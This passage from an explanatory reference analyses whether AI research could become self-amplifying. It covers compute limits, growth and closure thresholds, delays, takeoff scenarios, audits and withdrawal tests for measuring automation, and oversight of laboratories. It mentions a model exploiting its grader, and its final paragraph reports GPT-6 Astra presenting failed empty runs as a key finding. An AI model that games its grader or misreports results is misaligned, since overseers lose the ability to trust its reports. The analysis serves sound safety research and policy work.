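Permission is different because a company often cannot get more of it by paying more. Cunningham and colleagues cite reporting by *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years came to $85 billion. That sum is substantial but not decisive, since OpenAI alone had committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Developers can also move a project to a place where it is more welcome. A national restriction would be harder to avoid, and it could not be predicted from spending shares.

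On this evidence, the supply of finished chips, including their memory, was the main limit on how fast total computing power could grow in late 2026. Electrical power and permission could become the main limit instead, especially for the largest sites. A software loop that ran for several months would be limited by how much a laboratory could learn from experiments on its existing chips, because the stock of chips would hardly change in that time.

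### When revenue buys chips

Over a longer period, treating chips as food is less accurate, because AI helps to pay for them. Better models bring in revenue, which buys more chips, which train better models. Cunningham and colleagues add such economic loops to their model. Leaving out data, the growth condition then has three parts, which must add up to more than one:

- the loop gain from software alone;
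- the gain from revenue that buys compute for training;
- the gain from revenue that buys compute for research.

The earlier estimate for the software loop was 0.56. If a 1 per cent increase in training compute or algorithmic efficiency improves a company's models enough to raise revenue by 0.3 per cent, and chip purchases rise in proportion to revenue, the training loop adds 0.3. If compute also has 60 per cent of the control over research effort and the return to research is 1, the research loop adds 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The total is 1.04, so progress would accelerate even though the software loop is well below the threshold by itself.

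The 0.3 is invented, and there is little evidence for estimating the real number. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but some of that growth came from customers adopting existing models. Their budgets depend mainly on investors' expectations, which can rise faster than revenue or collapse before it does. The calculation also assumes that twice the money buys twice the chips. That may be true for one company, but when the whole industry bids for the same memory, some of the money only raises the price.

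Cunningham and colleagues expect these loops to be slower than the software loop. A better training method can be in use within weeks. To turn a better model into more computing power, a company must win customers or investors, then order chips, wait for them to be made, and find a building with enough electricity. Each stage can take months, and a new chip factory takes years. The loops also draw on the rest of the economy. If OpenAI's spending on compute tripled every year from $50 billion in 2026, it would reach about $4 trillion in 2030, comparable to the annual output of a large country. Unless AI had made the economy much more productive by then, nobody could pay for the next tripling.

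AI could also improve the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* attributes the growth of the leading systems, about 2.5-fold a year, equally to the number of chips and the power of each chip, which both grew 1.6-fold a year. Better design mainly increases the power of each chip. If AI doubled the pace of that improvement, each chip would become 2.56 times as powerful every year, and total growth would rise to about fourfold. Increasing the number of chips faster takes more factories and more people or robots to build them.

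Widening the boundary also makes closure harder to reach. In the five-step research loop, compute was food. Suppose it instead comes from a new step, chip making, that only people can do. Removing people then removes compute, and the RAF algorithm deletes the entire loop, even if AI can do all five research steps. Mining, power generation and construction would add more steps of the same kind. AI research could therefore pass the closure threshold many years before the industry that supplies it does.

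### Factories that import a few parts

Engineers met this problem when they considered machines that build copies of themselves. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, a 1980 NASA study, outlined a factory on the Moon that would start from a seed of about 100 tonnes and make more factories out of lunar soil. The plan allowed for importing some parts, such as microchips, that are light but very hard to manufacture and so would be easier to ship from Earth. Engineers often call such imports vitamin parts, because vitamins are substances the body needs in small amounts but cannot make.

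The study separated three questions about closure: whether the system can make every kind of part, whether it can make enough of each, and whether it can make them fast enough. The RAF test addresses the first, but an industry would have to meet all three conditions to grow on its own.

Partial closure lets the same imports support more growth, but growth still depends on them. Suppose a 100-tonne factory can make 95 per cent of the mass of each copy of itself, so each copy needs 5 tonnes from Earth. A yearly shipment of 100 tonnes is then enough for 20 new factories instead of one, but it is only enough for 20 a year, however many factories already exist. For the number of factories to double each year, shipments would have to double each year too.

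AI research resembles a factory of this kind, with chips again among the imports. But a copied factory always needs its 5 tonnes, whereas better software can get more research out of the same chip. How much more depends on σ. If cognitive work can replace experiments freely, research on a fixed stock of chips could keep speeding up. Otherwise, research eventually reaches a ceiling, and further growth requires more chips.

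## How fast growth can be once the threshold is passed

Even with enough chips, a research loop that has just passed a threshold may show no sudden change. A closed loop may not start immediately, and a loop gain slightly above one produces only slow growth. Each cycle also takes time, which limits the growth rate.

### Waiting for the first catalyst

In an example from Smith and colleagues, the string 0011 is the only catalyst for its own production. Almost nothing happens until one molecule of it forms without a catalyst. Hordijk and Steel point out that after such a start, a RAF set can in principle grow exponentially.

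The wait for the first molecule can be much longer than the growth that follows. If the uncatalysed reaction happens once every 1,000 hours on average, the first molecule takes about six weeks to appear. If the molecules then double every hour, there are a million copies less than a day later. There is a 14 per cent chance that the wait lasts more than twice the average. The network passes the RAF test throughout the wait, so the sudden rise does not show when closure occurred.

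In *Population Dynamics of Autocatalytic Sets in a Compartmentalized Spatial World* (2018), Hordijk, Naylor and colleagues simulated a RAF set with four parts. Food molecules catalyse the first part, but each of the others needs one uncatalysed reaction to start. In one run the four parts appeared at time steps 48, 75, 98 and 116, and in a second run they appeared in a different order. The catalysed reactions were only about ten times as fast as the uncatalysed ones, so the waits were much shorter than they would be in real chemistry.

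They also simulated another RAF set in 100 compartments. One of this set's products can catalyse a starting reaction. When that product could leak into neighbouring compartments, an average of 26 compartments contained the set by the end, compared with 16 when it could not.

By analogy, models could become able to do every research step some time before a company connected them into a loop that ran without people. The delay would depend more on caution, regulation and trust in the models than on chance. News that one laboratory had succeeded might shorten it for the others.

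### A delay in the loop

Once the loop is running, an improvement still takes time to return as faster research. Burtsev includes this delay, τ, in his equation for research capability:

dx/dt = r · f(x(t)) · exp[Φ(x(t − τ))]

The baseline rate of research, r, and the difficulty factor, f, work as before, but the boost from AI now depends on capability a time τ ago. A small lead, ξ, over the expected path then changes at the rate

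dξ/dt = vχa · ξ(t − τ) − vσ · ξ(t)

As before, v is the speed of progress, χa the gain that reaches a successor model and σ the frontier hardening. If the lead grows at a steady rate λ, the equation becomes

λ + vσ = vσR · e^(−λτ)

where R is χa/σ, the reproduction number derived earlier. At R = 1 the growth rate is zero, and it changes smoothly on either side. Suppose vσ is 1 per year, so that rising difficulty alone would erase 63 per cent of a lead in a year, and that τ is half a year. At R = 0.9, a lead halves in about ten years. At R = 1.1, it doubles in about eleven. Few people would notice the difference at the time.

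A lead grows faster with a higher R, but only up to a limit. The next table keeps τ at half a year, sets R to 2 and multiplies the speed of research.

| Speed of research | Time for a lead to double |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 months |
| 10 | 7.1 months |
| 100 | 6.1 months |
| Unlimited | 6 months |

A lead can grow at a rate of at most ln R/τ. Here R is 2 and τ is half a year, so the limit is 0.693/0.5, or about 1.39 per year. At that rate, the lead doubles every half year, once per trip round the loop. More spending can't make it double faster unless the money also shortens the trip or raises R. However, x itself can still rise faster than this limit when a company spends more on research.

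### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Most economic models leave out this delay, and some of them predict infinite progress in a finite time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that such growth is much harder to achieve than these models suggest.

Suppose capability A improves at a speed that depends only on its current level, so that dA/dt = f(A). A small rise dA takes a time dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the total time needed to reach infinity:

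t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity

If A grows at rate f(A), it becomes infinite in finite time when the integral of 1/f(A) from its starting value to infinity is finite. For f(A) = A², starting from A = 1, the integral is 1, so A becomes infinite after one unit of time. For f(A) = A log A, the integral is log(log A), which grows without limit, so A never becomes infinite, though its growth rate keeps rising. Starting from 10, A reaches 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, with about 0.7 units of time between each value and the next. This acceleration is self-sustaining, but it is not an intelligence explosion as Cunningham and colleagues define one.

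Few equations of this kind fall between exponential growth and growth to infinity in finite time. Ord suggests that a growth rate of A log A could describe a population of A researchers who each become slightly more productive as the population grows, but he considers this a narrow possibility.

When improvements arrive in rounds, growth always stays finite, because a finite number of rounds can only add a finite amount. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. Suppose each round adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. If A instead grew continuously at a rate of A² per round, it would reach infinity in the time the stepwise version takes to reach 2.

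Growth to infinity therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, which is possible only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, add up to two years. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, shrink too slowly, so their total grows without limit. If the rounds do shrink fast enough, the size of each improvement hardly matters, because even adding one unit per round would take A to infinity in a finite time.

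In an example that Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers run on the computers they improve, so each doubling of computer speed halves the time to the next. Doublings that take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on would reach infinite speed after four years. But if a minimum generation time prevents any doubling from taking less than three months, the acceleration stops after 3.75 years. From then on, speed doubles every three months, or 16-fold a year.

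*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for an equation with a fixed delay. With a return to research of 1.386, the equation without a delay reaches infinity in about 17 months. With a three-month delay, it never does, and the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Burtsev's limit gives the same doubling time for R = 1.386, because his x is the logarithm of A.

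The proof does not cover a loop that also has instantaneous feedback. The closest practical example is an agent that can rewrite its own scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) in seconds. Ord expects such fast loops to run out of improvements soon if the model stays the same. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much improvement they can produce.

Progress can be fast even when infinite growth is ruled out. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast and the speed then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as ten years did before.

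### What a generation takes

The generation time depends on what AI is improving. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) compares the delays for software, chip technology and chip production, and Ord gives examples at both extremes.

| What AI improves | Time before the improvement can help research |
|---|---|
| The scaffold around a model | As little as seconds |
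| A model that has already been trained | Much less than three months |
| A new model trained from scratch | About three months |
| Chip technology | Many months |
| The number of chip factories | Years |
| The basic method of printing chips | Decades |

A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that it would take about a year to make as many new chips as there are existing ones. They expect a sudden acceleration only if the feedback loop has short delays and each round brings a large improvement.

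Suppose the experiments for a new model take two months, the training run three months, and evaluation and deployment two weeks each, so that a full round takes six months. If AI made everything except training ten times as fast, the round would still take 3.3 months. At R = 2, the shortest possible doubling time for a lead would fall from 6 months to 3.3, and any large further reduction would require a shorter training run.

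Deployment is probably the easiest stage to shorten, since a company can use a finished model in its own research almost immediately. Experiments can be shorter if small tests predict the behaviour of large models. Evaluation can be faster if computers can grade the results, but some faults may appear only after a model has worked on a long project. The stages can also overlap, because a laboratory can test ideas for the next model while the current one trains.

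In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider training runs the most significant of the slow processes. A laboratory could avoid some training runs by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, or shorten them with more efficient methods. Chan and colleagues report no direct evidence of how far either approach can go.

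### Retraining from scratch

*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) examines how much training would slow an acceleration. Its central estimate is that, once AI does all the research, software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. For the whole cycle of research and training to run twice as fast, training time must also halve. A sixth doubling makes this possible if the laboratory uses it to train an equally good model with half the computing power, instead of a better model with the same amount.

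With retraining, progress still accelerates, but about 20 per cent more slowly. Retraining matters more in extreme scenarios. If one doubling of software would otherwise double the pace of progress, with retraining it takes two.

This calculation assumes that training runs have become shorter as progress has sped up. Forethought's second model assumes that full automation arrives suddenly, when training runs are still long and software is already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach infinity.

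| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The last row also starts with faster software progress than the others. Forethought concludes that with 100-day training runs, the whole acceleration is unlikely to take less than ten months, unless training gets shorter beforehand or improvements that don't require retraining are large.

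Forethought describes this work as a rough research note. Its second model also treats retraining as continuous, with no minimum generation time, so Ord's objection applies to it. The figures are better read as the time until progress reaches a limit that the model leaves out.

Software efficiency may be far from its limit. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that it could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after full automation, which is about 20 to 53 doublings. Seven doublings, if used only to shorten training, would cut a 100-day training run to less than a day. But a laboratory can shorten training this way only if it can spread each run over enough chips at once, and the steps of a training run have to happen in order.

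### Burtsev's four scenarios

Burtsev simulated four strengths of feedback to show how widely the outcomes can differ. Only the recursive gain, a, varies. As before, the current approach has its limit at x = 1 and AGI is at x = 0.5. Superintelligence is at x = 0.8, and the delay is half a year. The highest values of R follow from his formula.

| Scenario | Gain, a | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
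|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weak self-amplification | 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Temporary takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

With feedback, the time between AGI and superintelligence ranges from almost 53 years to less than six months. Feedback changes the date of superintelligence much more than the date of AGI because it has more time to accumulate. Even the weakest feedback brings superintelligence forward by 22 years.

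The interval also depends on when R falls back below one. This happens well before AGI when a = 3, at about x = 0.67 (roughly halfway between AGI and superintelligence) when a = 6, and only after superintelligence when a = 15. In the last case, the interval is shorter than the delay, so the AI that speeds up the final stretch predates AGI.

These scenarios illustrate mechanisms and are not forecasts. Burtsev set the baseline so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without feedback, roughly in line with expert surveys. Moving the superintelligence milestone from x = 0.8 to 0.7 would shorten the interval without feedback from 72 years to 32.

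Burtsev also tests how a hardware shortage would affect the scenario with a = 3. He assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and that the supply grows by about 28 per cent a year. If the supply at the time of AGI is twice what AGI needs, the wait for superintelligence grows from about 12 years to almost 16. But the assumed growth is much slower than the 2.5-fold yearly growth in chip sales that Epoch AI estimated. At that pace, there would be enough hardware in a little over four years, so it would not delay superintelligence in this scenario.

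### How an acceleration ends and restarts

An acceleration can end because rounds stop getting shorter or because improvements get harder to find. In the first case, progress can continue at a high but constant growth rate. Ord considers it plausible that AI research would reach both limits in turn. Progress would speed up as AI replaced slow human work, settle at a fast exponential rate once rounds could get no shorter, and level off as capability approached a ceiling.

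In Burtsev's model, rising difficulty eventually brings R back below one. Research then continues more slowly from the higher level it has reached.

A new approach to AI can start another period of self-amplifying progress. In the earlier example with a = 3, a discovery at x = 0.5 lifts R to about 1.5, and R stays above one until x reaches about 0.83. Progress would then consist of two self-amplifying periods with a slower one between them.

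The second episode might not start immediately. If the new approach made existing research tools less useful and χ fell to 0.5, R would be only 0.75 until the laboratory adapted its tools. But if AI could find new approaches itself, the limit might keep moving ahead of research and the first episode might not end. Burtsev's simulations do not test this, because they fix the limit in advance.

New hardware could also restart an acceleration. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software improvements could raise effective computing power by about 13 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits, and that better chip technology could add about six more. Better chips would also allow new software improvements designed for them. Because hardware improvements involve longer delays, such an acceleration would probably be more gradual than one driven by software alone.

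## Which observations would show that a threshold is near

Progress speeds up only slightly just above the growth threshold, and heavy spending can make progress fast even well below it. Burtsev concludes that rapid capability growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that research has become self-amplifying. Closure is just as hard to see from outside, since a loop with one human step left runs at the same speed now whether AI will take over that step next month or never, so better evidence has to come from inside the loop.

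### A step-by-step audit

This reference proposes an audit based on the RAF test. For each step in making a model, the auditor lists the inputs, the product and every known way of doing the step, crosses out the ways that need a person, and runs the RAF algorithm on what is left. The loop is closed if the surviving set contains a step that makes the next model. If it doesn't, the auditor adds a hypothetical way of doing one of the human steps without a person, then tries this with two steps, and so on, until the surviving set contains a step that makes the next model. The distance to closure is the smallest number of additions needed.

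In the five-step loop where only people can judge results, that distance is one. A company that has automated 60 of 100 steps may be closer to closure than one that has automated 95, if 39 of the first company's 40 human steps are on routes it doesn't need.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, some of which could supply the entries. A permission list records which actions AI may take, such as starting a training run, and how much human review each needs. But approval can be a formality, so a step listed as needing human review may already run without people. A short survey after each major decision could record whether AI supplied the options, the analysis or the recommendation that people adopted. Time-tracking software could show how long researchers spend on each activity, but an indispensable judgement may take only ten minutes a week.

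The audit also depends on a complete list of steps, including ones that are easy to forget, such as contractors writing practice tasks or an engineer restarting a crashed run at night. The list needs regular revision as the work changes.

Evidence is scarcest for the steps that probably matter most. Toner and colleagues rank research tasks on a ladder from engineering, through running experiments and forming ideas, to strategy and leadership. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, and they warn that little data on these may appear until shortly before full automation. They suggest measuring how quickly AI progresses up the lower rungs instead. That gives some guidance, but choosing a research programme may differ from engineering in kind as well as in difficulty.

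### A withdrawal test

An audit relies on opinions about what AI could do alone. This reference proposes a withdrawal test to check those opinions. A company stops all human input to one step for a fixed period, changes nothing else, and measures how far validated progress falls compared with similar teams that carry on as usual. Validated progress means improvement that people later confirm on tasks the models have not seen. Without this confirmation, a model that had learned to exploit its grader would appear to pass.

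In the original five-step loop, the model already does the proposing, coding, running and training, so removing people from those steps changes nothing. Removing them from judging stops the verdicts, so the loop produces no new models. If the laboratory can also train on results that a computer grades, it keeps producing new models without human judges, and any fall in progress shows how much the human verdicts contributed.

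The test must last at least one full round. If a round takes six months and the judges leave for only one month, the agents will keep producing ideas, code and results, and the laboratory may finish a training run based on the judges' earlier decisions. The failure appears only when the next model is due. Running the whole loop on a small model that trains in days would be quicker, but small experiments may be easier to judge than large ones.

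Testing one step at a time can miss some dependence on people. Suppose a laboratory can train its next model either on human judges' verdicts or on computer-graded practice tasks that people write. If only the judges or only the task writers leave, it can use the other method, but if both groups leave, it can't train the next model. A company that passes every single-step test would therefore still have to withdraw people from all the steps at once to show that it doesn't depend on them. People could watch for dangerous behaviour during the test, but any correction they made would count as human input.

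*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) offers the closest published comparison. It defines AI agents as automating most of a laboratory's research and engineering once giving them up would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. This measures how much the laboratory relies on AI rather than whether it can do without people. In the five-step loop, if four steps run at ten times their old speed, a round takes 1.4 days. Giving up AI would lengthen the round to 5 days, a 72 per cent loss of speed. If the layoffs doubled the judging time, the round would take 2.4 days, a 42 per cent loss. The laboratory would therefore meet the definition, even though it could not produce another model without the people who do the judging.

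### Why near-closure leaves little trace

Suppose again that each of the five steps takes a day and that AI does a step ten times as fast. As AI takes over one step after another, the loop runs 1.2, 1.6, 2.2, 3.6 and finally 10 times as fast. The last step nearly triples the speed, but nothing about a laboratory running at 3.6 times its original speed shows when AI will take over that step. Chan, Padarath and colleagues likewise say that automating a final human bottleneck could speed up progress dramatically while changing their own metrics only slightly.

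Staff numbers are no better as a warning. AI can make the remaining human work more valuable, so a company may keep its researchers, or hire more, until just before it stops needing them.

The share of research spending that goes to computing power should rise as AI replaces people, but it also rises when chips get more expensive or training runs get larger. A broader version, Philip Trammell's network-adjusted capital share, is more relevant to the closure threshold because it would measure how far a process could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in its supply chain. If a laboratory spends 70 per cent of its budget on computing power, and 40 per cent of that money ends up as wages at its suppliers, a simple version of the adjusted share is 42 per cent. Like any share of spending, it can overlook a step that costs little and has no substitute, such as the work of a human judge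 who earns 1 per cent of the budget but without whom the process can't sustain itself.

### Estimating the loop gain over time

Cunningham and colleagues say that estimating the loop gain, tracking it and projecting when it might pass one is arguably the most important empirical exercise for judging whether acceleration will sustain itself. Their paper includes a wish list of data that companies could collect and publish. The table groups the main items by the part of the loop gain they would help estimate.

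| Part of the loop gain | Useful data | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | Training compute of recent models; research spending on staff, experiments and AI workers | The method assumes steady growth |
| Response of research effort to capability | Randomised trials with more and less capable models | Results vary widely between teams |
| Response of capability to algorithms | Efficiency gains at several sizes of model | Some gains appear only at large scale |

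Spending shares matter because Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of research effort by averaging the growth of its inputs on a logarithmic scale, weighted by spending. Suppose a laboratory spends 40 per cent of its research budget on staff, 50 per cent on experiments and 10 per cent on running AI workers, and these inputs grow 2-fold, 3-fold and 100-fold respectively in a year. Research effort then grows 3.6-fold. Someone who left out the AI workers would calculate 2.5-fold growth and overestimate the return to research by 40 per cent.

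A sudden change in the growth rate of effort causes the opposite error. If effort has been tripling each year and starts growing tenfold each year, the estimated return would at first drop from 1 to about 0.5 because algorithmic progress takes time to respond, even though research had not become harder.

To measure how effort responds to capability, a company could give some teams its new model, leave others with the previous one, and compare their validated progress over whole projects. The loop gain depends on the difference between the two models, not on the total benefit of AI. If both make researchers four times as productive, switching to the new model adds nothing, and the loop gain at that point is zero.

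Such trials need to compare models that are far enough apart on the index. Suppose the results of similar teams typically differ by a factor of about 1.6. If the models were one point apart, a trial would need about 1,400 teams in each group to distinguish the break-even gain of 15 per cent per index point from the earlier estimate of 9 per cent. With models five points apart, it would need only 55 teams in each group, but it would measure the average gain over those five points and could miss a recent rise. The trial would need fewer teams still if every team used both models in turn.

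An easier method is to estimate the loop gain from spending alone. Cunningham and colleagues treat AI labour as the number of AI workers multiplied by their quality, and older estimates imply that one index point is worth 16 to 35 per cent more workers. If the return to research is 1, the loop gain is between 0.98 and 1.95 times the share of research spending that goes to running AI workers. At a 10 per cent share, the gain would be 0.1 to 0.2. Under the higher quality estimate, it would reach one when the share passed about half, while under the lower estimate it would stay below one at any share. The spending share is therefore among the most useful numbers a company could release, but Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on it. The quality estimates are also shaky, because they combine two studies that covered different tasks and model generations.

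Acceleration with staff and computing power held constant would be more direct evidence. A leading company is unlikely to freeze either, but it could isolate one team with fixed numbers of people and chips. The team would use its own improvements to train each successor model with the same computing power, and the company would record how fast the team's methods improved. If the rate of improvement rose over several generations, that would be a strong sign that a threshold is near, though a rise over only one or two could be temporary.

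A small team might also miss gains that need scale. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms raise capability only until they make full use of the available computing power. The team's progress would then stall, though a larger laboratory's might not.

Cycle time, the time between one model's arrival in the laboratory and its successor's, is easier to record. But it does not affect where the threshold lies, so it is better evidence of how fast an acceleration would be than of how near it is. A company can also make the cycle look shorter by releasing smaller updates.

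The share of AI's potential improvements that reaches the next model affects the threshold, but the acceptance rate of AI's proposals is a poor measure of that share. If AI makes 3,000 proposals instead of 1,000 and the laboratory accepts 300 instead of 200, the acceptance rate halves while AI's contribution probably grows. A better measure would compare the gains that proposals showed in early tests with the efficiency lost when the laboratory retrains a model without the AI-made changes. Repeating this measurement as the laboratory adds agents would help show whether human review or experiments are failing to keep up.

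### Critical slowing down

Ecologists and climate scientists look for a general warning sign called critical slowing down, which Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed in 2009. Near some tipping points, the forces that return a system to its usual state get weaker, so it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Each measurement of the system then resembles the previous one more closely, and the fluctuations get larger.

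Burtsev's equation has this property. The disturbance is a small lead over the expected path, which fades if R is below one. With the earlier values, a delay of half a year and vσ equal to 1 per year, it fades as follows:

| R | Time for a lead to halve |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 years |
| 0.75 | 3.9 years |
| 0.9 | 10 years |
| 0.95 | 20 years |

The slowing occurs in the model, but it would take too long to detect to be useful as a warning. Suppose a company releases an AI model every three months. The correlation between one release's deviation from the trend and the next release's would be about 0.91 at R = 0.5 and 0.98 at R = 0.9. Telling these values apart would take roughly 120 releases, or 30 years, with R constant throughout, and three years provide only 12 releases. Measuring weekly would hardly help, because precision depends mainly on the length of the record. Irregular release dates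 and noisy benchmarks make the two values even harder to tell apart.

The method also fails in other fields. A large shock can push a system past a tipping point while it still recovers quickly from small shocks, and a fast-changing system can cross one before its data show slower recovery. Larger outside disturbances, such as an investment boom in AI, widen a system's swings even if its stability has not changed. Some systems also recover more slowly before a gradual change that involves no tipping point.

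Closure can happen without any slowing beforehand. In Jain and Krishna's model, a single new link completes the first loop, so there is no gradual weakening to detect.

### Signs that are easy to misread

Fast gains on benchmarks show what AI might be able to do in research, and they come earlier than most other evidence. But larger training runs can raise scores without any feedback from AI to research. Benchmark tasks also have clearer goals than real projects, and some answers may have leaked into the training data.

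Lines of code measure volume, which rises if models write longer programs or if engineers start minor jobs that nobody would have bothered with before. The metrics of Chan, Padarath and colleagues include a more informative one, the share of AI-made code and analyses in which somebody later finds a defect, broken down by how much human review the work received. Even this can make AI look better than it is if a company's checks catch human mistakes more reliably than AI mistakes.

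Novelty distorts staff estimates of speed-up at first, and rising expectations distort them later. Researchers may also stop counting a task once AI does all of it. Above all, the estimates usually describe the total benefit of AI, whereas the loop gain depends on the benefit of one more step in capability. Staff reports of where AI still fails are more useful, and Toner and colleagues rate staff members' qualitative impressions among the most valuable indicators that are feasible to collect now.

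### Proposed thresholds and access to the data

Developers and researchers have proposed several thresholds. In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues reported the two company thresholds below.

| Source | Threshold | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two years of 2018–2024 AI progress take one year | Speed |
| OpenAI, "High" level | Every researcher gains the equivalent of a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Help to researchers |
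| Clymer and colleagues, automation | Giving up AI agents would cost more than losing half of the technical staff | Reliance on AI |
| Clymer and colleagues, rapid improvement | AI can reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with little computing power and little human help | Speed with limited inputs |

None of these is the closure threshold or the growth threshold. A laboratory could double its pace through extra spending while its loop gain stayed below one. The rapid-improvement threshold comes closest to both, because it allows only a handful of outside people with generic technical skills and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. But a loop that was slowing down could still cross it if the first few months brought enough progress. Clymer and colleagues propose no specific metric for it, and they describe their thresholds as communication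 tools rather than triggers for action.

Outsiders can estimate a few of the relevant quantities, such as staff numbers and total computing power, but most of the data exists only inside the companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, but according to Toner and colleagues, it does little to reveal how far they have automated research. Later in 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues found that mandatory reporting rules still either covered internal AI research inadequately or did not specify which indicators to report.

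They suggest that governments consider requiring companies to file standard reports on how they divide research spending, what fraction of research contributions AI makes, how fast algorithms improve, and what incidents internal systems cause. The strictest rules would apply to companies whose AI is at the frontier of research ability or above some fixed level of it. Early reporting matters because most of these measures lag behind events, which leaves less time to respond.

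Companies have reasons to keep such data private, since a breakdown of computing power reveals their resources and strategy. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose confidential reports to governments, possibly combined into industry-wide totals. Totals would be enough to track spending, but closure could easily go unnoticed in them, because one closed loop among several companies might barely change the total. Toner and colleagues add that companies now tell governments some things informally, and strict legal duties could make them more guarded.

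Somebody also has to check the reports, because a company might understate automation to avoid government intervention or choose figures that attract investors. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest placing independent auditors or supervisors inside some companies, and cite the American regulators of nuclear power and banking as models. A withdrawal test would need such an observer to confirm that nobody secretly helped.

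Even full access to one company would not be enough to estimate the loop gain of the whole industry, which also depends on how an improvement at one laboratory affects research at the others. Rivals are unlikely to share the data needed to measure this with one another, so a government body or an auditor with access to several laboratories would have to make the estimate.

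## What had been measured by late 2026

The evidence available in early December 2026 comes from AI companies' records of their own work, a few outside tests and several measures of AI progress. No company appears to have published the results of a step-by-step audit or a withdrawal test. AI was doing far more of the research than in January, although people still made the main decisions. The measures of progress conflict on whether this had sped up research.

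### What AI can do unaided

OpenAI has published two reports on how its researchers use coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks over many steps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that in October agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

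A round of research needs many tasks to succeed in turn. If five tasks each had a 46 per cent chance of success, all five would succeed only 2 per cent of the time. An agent that can check its results can retry the tasks it fails. With up to three independent attempts at each task, all five would succeed 42 per cent of the time. Real agents would gain less, since an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again.

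*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) explains how OpenAI made earlier estimates of this kind. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Leaving them out probably overstates the agents' success rate, because open-ended work is the hardest to grade. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so the success rates do not describe all the work they do. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

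The September report also sorts the agents' work into six phases of research: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Use of agents grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. This is weak evidence about planning, because choosing a research direction takes far fewer words than coding an experiment. According to OpenAI's description of the work, which is more informative, people still set the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

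Agents had replaced people in at least one supporting role. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help researchers fix problems with their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as researchers took these problems to agents, and one team stopped holding them.

Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it. In the RAF test's terms, a model and a person together catalysed most of these changes. Some of the steering may have been habit or company policy, so AI might have been able to complete more than 12 per cent of the changes alone.

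The best outside evidence comes from Epoch AI, which tested models on its own work. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on average met 65 per cent of the requirements for a human employee. Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision on every task.

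One failure shows why judging results is hard to automate. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set the output limit too low for them to finish their answers, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the empty runs as a key finding about what the models could do. A person who checked only the final write-up might have believed it, and in a closed loop the mistake could have influenced the next round of research.

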